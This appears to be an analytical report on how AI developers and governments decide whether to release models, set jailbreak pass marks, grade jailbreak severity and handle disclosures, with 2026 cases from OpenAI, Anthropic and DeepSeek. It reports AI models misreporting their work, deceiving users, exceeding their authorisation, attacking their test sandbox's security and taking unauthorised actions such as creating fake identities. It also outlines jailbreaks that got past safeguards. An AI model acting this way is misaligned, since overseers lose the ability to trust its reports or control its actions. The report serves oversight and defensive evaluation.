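| External deployment | Customers | More safety tests; automated attacks; outside testers for the most capable models; a review of alerts from internal use |

During internal deployment the model can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. OpenAI therefore treats the move out of isolation as a release decision in its own right. For GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched in September 2026, OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use, meaning that employees had to wait for the result. (Alignment here is the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends.)

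The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any of the three stages, and the board committee still oversees them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short of the standard. The standard still has no public numerical threshold.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Microsoft uses benchmark results mainly to decide which models need a closer look. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), it benchmarks its most advanced models on general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. It runs these tests during and after the main training phase, after the refinement that follows, and before deployment, then repeats them at least every six months.

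At Microsoft, a model that does well enough on initial tests gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out everything it can do. They may retrain it, give it tools or have several copies work together, using resources like those of the attackers in the threat model. They then rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs further review and stronger safeguards, after which testers rate it again. Microsoft can release it only if the new rating is low or medium. If the company can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

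The thresholds between these ratings are qualitative, which Microsoft argues gives it "important flexibility" while the science is young. Qualitative thresholds are reasonable for rating capabilities, but they become a problem when the rating also accounts for safeguards. Refusal training can help lower a rating from high to medium, but the knowledge remains in the model and a jailbreak may extract it. How far the rating should fall depends on how often jailbreaks succeed, and the framework doesn't specify what success rate would turn a "medium" back into a "high".

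Microsoft leaves the choice of outside testers to internal experts who are independent of the team that built the model. It also considers how much the model adds to already available tools, including downloadable models. This could allow the same reasoning as the competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the 2025 edition of the framework, Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates made the final decision.

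Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to judge a safety case adequate before general release. Both companies described dangerous capabilities in words, and neither tied a release to a maximum attack success rate.

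At all four companies, people decide whether to release a model, using the test result as evidence. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 was a rare attempt to base the decision on a fixed threshold instead.

### What can a company do with a bad result?

A bad result doesn't have to end in cancellation. Companies have responded to worrying tests in at least five ways.

| Outcome | Case | What the tests had found |
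|---|---|---|
| Release anyway | xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | A dishonesty rate above the company's own limit |
| Release with stronger safeguards | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Hacking skills close to those of more powerful models |
| Release to vetted users only | Advanced hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws without help |
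| Delay | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking skills |
| Cancellation | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model misreported its work and exceeded its permissions |

Anthropic released earlier models in Sonnet, its mid-range line, without the cybersecurity safeguards of its top models. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Sonnet 5.5 got these safeguards because of its capabilities. They restrict risky requests and pass some tasks to another model, so Anthropic could keep its launch date, though some users would get worse service.

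GPT-6 Astra went through three of these outcomes in about a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking skills, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The "cannot rule out" wording puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI did not conclude that the model was at the critical level until *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed these precautions by more than three weeks.

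Strong evidence supported the critical rating. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

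OpenAI meanwhile worked on the safeguards. In its tests of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests seem to cover only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and account monitoring around it. Even with a failure rate of 8.5%, an attacker would get past the refusals within ten attempts about 59% of the time, if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

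OpenAI judged that the safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The jailbreak test results informed that decision, but OpenAI set no pass mark for them and did not say how much weight it gave them. Readers therefore can't tell whether 85% would have been enough, or whether 91.5% would have been too low without the other layers.

The launch followed on 3 September. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most powerful hacking functions remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious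 connection to security. It gave no figure for how often this would happen.

Rival companies can respond differently to similar worries. In August, OpenAI paused some of its model work days after Anthropic said it saw no need for a slowdown, because its safeguards were strong enough (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic may well have been right about its own systems, but without a shared pass mark, outsiders could not tell whether the two companies had different evidence or different standards.

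### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests, and OpenAI confirmed this to Reuters. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also criticized how it reported its work to users. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately.

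吕 reports that the model did worse than before on two key tests, honest disclosure and staying within the task the user had authorised. It sometimes carried on without clear permission and tried to call outside tools or services, even when this could be unsafe.

These failures mainly concern the model's own conduct, and a user doing ordinary work could have run into them with no attacker involved. A red team that counted only successful jailbreaks might have passed GPT-6.1 Astra with a good score, because a model can refuse every request for malicious code and still give a false account of what it did on a harmless task. The release decision therefore needs other conditions besides attack success.

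OpenAI had already built tests of this kind for the previous model. They gave an AI agent a very hard hacking exercise and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original exercise, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of the model's actions, and the testers watched whether the model gave up, looked for a safer way or tried to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round it.

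On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, it shelved Astra's successor for bad conduct. A good result evidently doesn't carry over to the next version, so testers have to repeat the conduct tests for each new model, just as they repeat the attacks.

The Associated Press, in Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Stanciuc wrote that OpenAI had called off the launch and would work on making the next models safer. Stanciuc's description seems more accurate for this version.

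The case is good evidence that a test result can stop a commercial launch. OpenAI cancelled a planned product the day before its annual developer conference, while the company was expected to list on the stock market. The case is much weaker evidence that a *fixed* condition can stop a launch. Jain mentioned a bar but did not say where it was set, and 吕 describes the failures as declines from the previous version. The executives may have applied a limit they had set in advance, or they may have looked at the results and judged them bad enough to cancel. These two procedures would lead to different decisions in a closer case.

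### Government testers before release

Governments could supply an independent check. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both rely on companies' cooperation. In September 2026, the UK institute lost that cooperation for new OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The UK institute's tests can find things that matter for a release decision. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Some models tried to create fake online identities, and some tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. This again was misconduct by the models themselves. (The counts don't show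 that Mythos 5 was more prone to it, because that would depend on how many tests each model took.)

In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with customers approved one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A request like this can change who gets a model and when, whatever the company's own framework says. But to prepare for one, a company needs to know what result would satisfy officials, and it can't learn that from case-by-case approval.

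The White House's voluntary tests of August 2026 cover hacking ability and produce no attack success rate.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (those large enough to affect society as a whole). The duties have applied since August 2025, and the act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria for managing risk. Developers define what level of risk is acceptable, and the code sets no maximum attack success rate.

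California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover both internal use and public release of their models. The act doesn't set a threshold for attack success, and whether a developer can be fined for breaking its framework depends on what it chose to put in it.

These laws already shape company procedures. Microsoft runs its first round of benchmarks on any model that falls under the EU act, the California act or New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU code and the California act. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used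 in training. One model may therefore have to satisfy two sets of rules with different definitions.

A law could set a maximum attack success rate, but lawmakers would then also have to specify the goals, the number of attempts and the judge, and update them all as attacks change. Requiring a company to state its own standard and keep to it is easier, but the company can choose a standard that nobody can check.

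### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues measured how common such standards are. They scored twelve companies' written commitments against 65 criteria and gave a reason and supporting quotes for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

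| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 28% |

The last row matters most for pass marks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and even combining the companies' best practices would earn little more than a quarter of the marks for tolerances and thresholds. A company therefore has very little to copy from its competitors in this area, although it could copy most of what it needs for better governance.

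The standard behind the scores is an if-then rule. If a model reaches a measured level of danger, its safeguards must reach a measured level of strength, and the company must use a risk model to explain why that strength is enough. If the safeguards can't reach it, the company pauses. For the dealership, a complete rule might require that attacks achieve less than 1% of their goals if the chatbot has access to the real price list, but allow 10% if it has never had access.

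Companies scored poorly on governance, although high scores were achievable. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, which makes even an exact threshold hard to enforce.

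The scores have limits, which Stelling and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. They record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The criteria come from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment, so a company that manages risk by another sensible method could score badly. The assessment dates from 2025, and Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have published new frameworks since. Even so, a median of 18% is too low for scoring details to explain, and Microsoft's 2026 thresholds are still qualitative.

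### Should a number bind the decision?

The best argument for a binding limit on attack success is that it still applies when the pressure to launch is greatest. By the time a test result arrives, staff have announced dates, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to launch, so the developer is tempted to make an exception.

Exceptions can quickly make a test less effective at blocking unsafe systems. Suppose an unsafe system fails the test 90% of the time, and managers overrule a third of the failures. The system is released in the 10% of cases where it passes and in another 30% where managers overrule the test. Its chance of release has risen from 10% to 40%, though the test is as accurate as before.

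A numeric limit also protects testers who report bad results. If the limit is 1% and a tester reports an attack success rate of 1.4%, the tester doesn't have to persuade an executive that the chatbot "feels" unsafe, because the executive has to justify any exception.

Those who prefer judgement can reply that a numerical limit covers only the failures its designers thought of. A jailbreak limit would not have caught the dishonesty of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic conceded when it released Sonnet 5.5 that no set of evaluations reliably catches every possible failure, as 吕 notes. Companies can add more conditions, but each strict condition also raises the chance of blocking a good system. If a release depends on passing 20 independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of failing a good system by chance, that system will fail at least one about 64% of the time. Somebody therefore has to be able to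 examine a failure and judge whether it is meaningful.

Relying on judgement can make a release rule too loose. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety commentator ailabwatch complained that the 2025 revision listed several kinds of evidence that a model is aligned but required only an unspecified subset of them. Under such a rule, a company can run all the tests and then rely on the ones that went well.

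A written safety case is one way to discipline judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the GPT-6.1 Astra decision became public, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI admits that full safety cases of the kind used in aviation are still an aspiration. Written safety cases would at least make decision-makers record their reasons, so that a critic could later find any mistakes.

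The two arguments can be reconciled because they mostly concern different errors. A binding number guards against releasing a system that failed its test, while judgement can catch one that passed a test that measured the wrong thing. A company can use both if the number can block a release but can't require one. A system that missed the pass mark could be released only after passing a retest under rules fixed in advance. If a system met the mark, the reviewers could still refuse to release it. At the dealership, a result of 1.4% would postpone the launch whatever the manager thought. With a result of 0.6%, the manager could still postpone it, for example because the chatbot had started telling customers that it had booked test drives when it hadn't.

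## What happens when a released system is broken?

Suppose the dealership's chatbot passes its tests and goes live, and a week later a customer posts a screenshot of it quoting the price of a specific car. The managers don't yet know how the customer did it or whether it would work again. If they leave the chatbot running, other people may copy the trick, but switching it off would deny the service to every honest customer because of what may have been one lucky reply.

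Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the US government made the choice for it.

### The first three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 largely on the grounds that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In the launch announcement, which ITPro quotes, the company reported that outsiders competing for bounties had found none in over 1,000 hours, and that external red teams had also failed to find one. Anthropic later put the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute. The safeguards were active in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

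If the bounty hunters' chance of success was the same in every hour, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak support an estimate that finding one takes at least 333 hours on average. That is a strong result against attackers like them, but it doesn't cover narrower jailbreaks, which Anthropic expected people to find. The company also thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* relays the critics' point that the UK institute had already made progress towards a jailbreak in its initial testing window.

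The report of a bypass discussed earlier came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that the researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Next Web (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. The Decoder reported that five other companies had also helped trigger the crackdown. President Trump approved the crackdown, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

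The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
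| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

### Four definitions of a broken model

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether what Fable 5 had written for the Amazon researchers was serious, though they seem to have mostly agreed on what it had written. At almost the same time, Anthropic was in a separate argument with the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator. Each party had its own idea of what counts as a successful attack.

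| Who | What they treated as a serious failure | Was Fable 5 broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny the Liberator | The model gives useful answers on subjects it is supposed to refuse | Yes |
| US officials | A bypass gives access to dangerous hacking skills | Yes |
| Anthropic | Someone gets past the main safeguards and gains real help with a serious attack | No |
| Katie Moussouris, security expert | A bypass helps attackers, instead of doing what defenders do every day | No |

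In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied to Pliny that he had talked the model out of its own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It said that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It is easy to mistake another model's output for Fable 5's because a weaker model answers when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

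Anthropic's response to the Amazon report relied on the comparison described earlier, in which every other model it tried reproduced the exploit demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei told officials the bypass was narrow. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the official reaction far out of proportion to the researchers' findings.

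Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune, but they gave the public little evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order contained no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. An Amazon spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" but declined to discuss what the company had told them, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. The Decoder adds that officials disliked what they saw as a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic handled the release, so the jailbreak may not have been their only reason for the order.

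Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the particular outputs in the report did little harm, but weaker evidence about the technique. Weak models can find easy flaws, so the officials could reasonably ask what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same technique on harder software. Trying it on vulnerabilities that the weaker models miss would help answer that. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

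The company also called the case borderline, meaning that the requests fell within its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit code. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. It rates finding flaws that other tools can already find as "low-risk" and developing exploits as "high-risk", and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that list, the one demonstration looks like a real failure of the safeguards, though not a severe one.

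Anthropic mainly objected to the standard. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, it argued, no company could release a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. This argument works against a rule that applies to all models. A government could apply a strict rule only to the most capable ones, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But nobody had announced such a rule before the launch. The developer had spent thousands of hours testing for universal jailbreaks, but the officials acted on a narrow one, so that testing had no bearing on their decision. A developer that sets a pass mark for release should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the model, and find out whether the government agrees.

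### Nineteen days offline

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Anthropic says that the replies that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many more harmless requests are flagged, so outsiders cannot tell how much the repair inconveniences users.

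Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 for its leaderboard in July, after the relaunch, and found no universal jailbreak among the static attacks it tried.

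The episode is a rare real test of how quickly a developer can correct a deployment. The safety case for a hypothetical assistant, discussed earlier, allowed one month. Anthropic was well within that limit. It had shut down Fable 5 by 10 pm on the day of the order, less than five hours after receiving it, and had a repaired version running 19 days later. However, Anthropic acted under a legal order that it thought mistaken, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a company would act on its own when a shutdown is expensive.

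A full shutdown was also a crude remedy. At launch, Anthropic had handled its doubts about biology by sending nearly all biology requests to a weaker model. It could have done the same with cybersecurity requests while it retrained the classifier. The export controls ruled this out because they applied to the whole model.

Anthropic also promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing. The company had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which lets staff study a jailbreak afterwards and look for other people who used it.

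### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Companies and governments need to agree on how bad a jailbreak is to respond in proportion. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

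Graders score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do the job just as well | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
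| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The axes measure different skills. A jailbreak may need a very clever prompt but produce code that any amateur can run, or need no prompting skill but produce something only an expert can use.

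The graders add the four scores, and the total determines the level. If the score for capability gain is zero, they assign level 0 without considering the other three. Otherwise, they may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic lists some reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced something alarming in its own right, no fix is possible soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open problem.

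The floor has the same purpose as fixing a pass mark before a test. A company that has calculated a level of 3 can't decide afterwards that the jailbreak was really a 1. But the company may still choose low scores when it calculates the level, and a zero for capability gain reduces any finding to level 0.

Judgement is necessary because adding the scores can hide a danger. A secret, narrow jailbreak that gives an expert something new could score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes, which is the same total as a mediocre jailbreak that scores 1 on all four.

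The table works through Anthropic's Log4Shell example, mentioned earlier, in which a jailbroken model finds that vulnerability at two different dates.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| Other tools that can find it | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Above 0 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds nothing else | Not scored |
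| Ease and discoverability | Scored | Not scored |
| Calculated level | Depends on the total | 0 |

The model behaves the same way both times, and only the baseline has changed. In 2021, graders might also have raised the calculated level, because the stated reasons for raising it include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

A severity level can therefore fall without any work by the blue team. If another company releases a model that finds the same vulnerabilities for anyone who asks, every similar jailbreak becomes less severe. Severity levels are sensible for deciding which problem to fix first, but they would be a poor measure of whether a company's safeguards are improving.

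On Anthropic's account of the weaker models, the Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain and be rated level 0. The officials would have disputed that zero, so the scale would not have settled the argument, but it might have shortened it because both sides would have known which experiment to run. Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute and gave the most power to the axis its own defence had relied on. That is a good reason for someone else to own the final version, though it doesn't make the axis wrong.

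### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum's rating system of November 2026 uses three factors, which Ferreira lists as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation, but Ferreira lists nothing like Anthropic's fourth factor, discoverability. If someone published a secret jailbreak, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum on Anthropic's scale, but a rating based only on the other three factors would stay the same even though the danger had increased.

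Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scoring system that borrows from CVSS and gives a jailbreak a higher score the more models and vendors it affects. This can conflict with scoring by capability gain. A jailbreak that works on ten models has a wide reach, but if those ten can all do the same thing, an attacker gains little by using it on an eleventh.

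The experience with CVSS is a warning against relying on severity scores alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that the scores measure severity "in a vacuum", without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected machine is. It cites research in which fixing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than picking them at random, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for the federal government.

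A jailbreak's danger likewise depends on where the model is running. Jailbreaking a chatbot that only talks is much less serious than jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers, even if the prompt is identical. The dealership would care far more about its price jailbreak if the chatbot could also sign sales contracts. Anthropic's draft leaves out this context, except where graders use their discretion to raise a level. A developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most never adjusted CVSS scores.

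Resilient Cyber also wants an independent body to maintain the scale, because companies that grade jailbreaks of their own models will struggle to be believed. It favors OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project.

### What should a post-mortem record?

A severity level helps a company decide how fast to react. To keep the failure from recurring, the company also has to work out why its testing didn't prevent it. The red team learns nothing from a post-mortem that records only that a user found a jailbreak and the company blocked it.

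To narrow down the cause, investigators can first run the attack on the exact version that passed the tests. If the attack fails, somebody changed the system after testing, and the remedy is to retest after every change. If it works, they search the test records for the same attack or a similar one. If the records contain one, either the judge marked a successful attack as a failure or the pass mark allowed it. If they don't, nobody tried the attack, and the fault lies in the threat model, the goals or the number of attempts.

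The table applies this to the dealership's screenshot, with an invented explanation for each possible fault.

| Fault | What investigators find | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The customer uploaded a photo of a brochure, and testers had only typed text | Repeat the goals with images |
| Goals | The customer asked for monthly payments and added them up | Add goals about payments, deposits and discounts |
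| Attempts | Testers had tried similar prompts, but only five times per goal | Try each goal 100 times |
| Judge | A tester got the same reply, but the program missed a price written in words | Check the judge on prices in words, and score the old replies again |
| Pass mark | The attack had worked in testing and fell within the permitted 1% | Set a separate, stricter limit for this kind of goal |

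A judge's error affects more than one incident. If the judging program missed prices written in words, every earlier attack success rate was too low, including the rates for versions still in use.

The record should also name the person responsible for the new test and give the date it first ran. It should include the attack success rate and the over-blocking rate before and after the repair, for both the original prompt and new variants.

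By this standard, Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 episode is about half complete as a post-mortem. It includes the timeline, the comparison with other models, the repair, and the repair's success against the original technique. It doesn't identify a pre-launch test that should have caught the problem, or a new test that would catch a variant. The pass mark was most likely at fault. Testers looking for universal jailbreaks could have found the Amazon technique, noted that it was narrow, and still reported that the model had passed. A useful new test would measure narrow jailbreaks separately.

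### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

The simplest lesson from a failure is to try the same attack again on the next version, which software engineers call a regression test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) showed what can happen without an effective regression test. The three FAR.AI researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

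The model refused every harmful request that the researchers made openly. They then used a jailbreak that someone had written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model and succeeded 100% of the time in every area. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. The researchers estimate that the public jailbreak takes an attacker about 15 minutes and that the other two attacks take 45 and 150 minutes.

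A developer that tested only plain requests would have measured an attack success rate of 0% for this model, even though it was almost defenceless. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so a drop in answer quality offered little protection.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards did not address the known attack. They can't tell whether DeepSeek never tried the old jailbreak on the new model, or tried it and released the model anyway. Fifteen minutes of testing would have revealed the problem, so the failure is hard to blame on the difficulty of AI safety.

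Timing matters much more for DeepSeek than it did for Anthropic, because anyone can download V4-Pro. DeepSeek could add filters to its own online service, where the researchers ran their attacks, but it can't repair or recall the copies on other people's computers. The regression test has to happen before release because a post-mortem can only help the next model. The failure also affects other companies, because graders measure capability gain against existing tools, which now include a jailbroken V4-Pro. A jailbreak of a rival model that yields nothing better would therefore score lower than before.

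### Why outsiders struggle to report jailbreaks

Post-mortems depend on someone reporting the failure to the developer. Amazon could reach the White House by phone, but an independent researcher may not find an address to write to. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, described the obstacles to reporting in August 2026.

Many companies have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their vulnerability reporting programmes, where they have one. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no field for explaining a method and give no confirmation that anyone has read the report. SpaceXAI offers an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical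 weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google argues that jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix, so a disclosure programme is unsuited to them. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience with the Amazon technique partly supports their view. The company had a new classifier within three weeks, though it raised more false alarms.

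OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers who have been accepted into their programmes and have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers to discuss even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be allowed to warn the competitor. Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. But the agreements still apply after the jailbreak is fixed, when that reason no longer holds.

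The companies also grade the reports themselves, mostly by criteria that researchers can't see. They like to announce that their models have withstood testing, which gives them a motive to score a successful attack low. They may even have a reason not to reply, since legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help people who later sue a company for negligence.

Researchers face legal risks. Most usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful outputs, and the promises that protect ordinary security researchers from legal action may not cover jailbreaks. Faced with this, some people just post their findings on social media.

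After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic showed that better terms are possible by opening a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model, which anyone can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think political pressure explains why it is open while Anthropic's programme for weapons is closed, even though the potential harm from weapons is at least as great. Another possible explanation is that a leaked method for a biological weapon is harder to defend against than a software flaw, which somebody can patch.

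### From private reports to a clearinghouse

Gleave and Barton-Cooper ask developers to make several changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should cover the harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. The agreements should also let researchers notify governments and other affected companies. Reporting channels should stay open all year. Developers should publish their criteria for grading severity and let researchers appeal a grade to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders would have to sign the decision and include it in published statistics.

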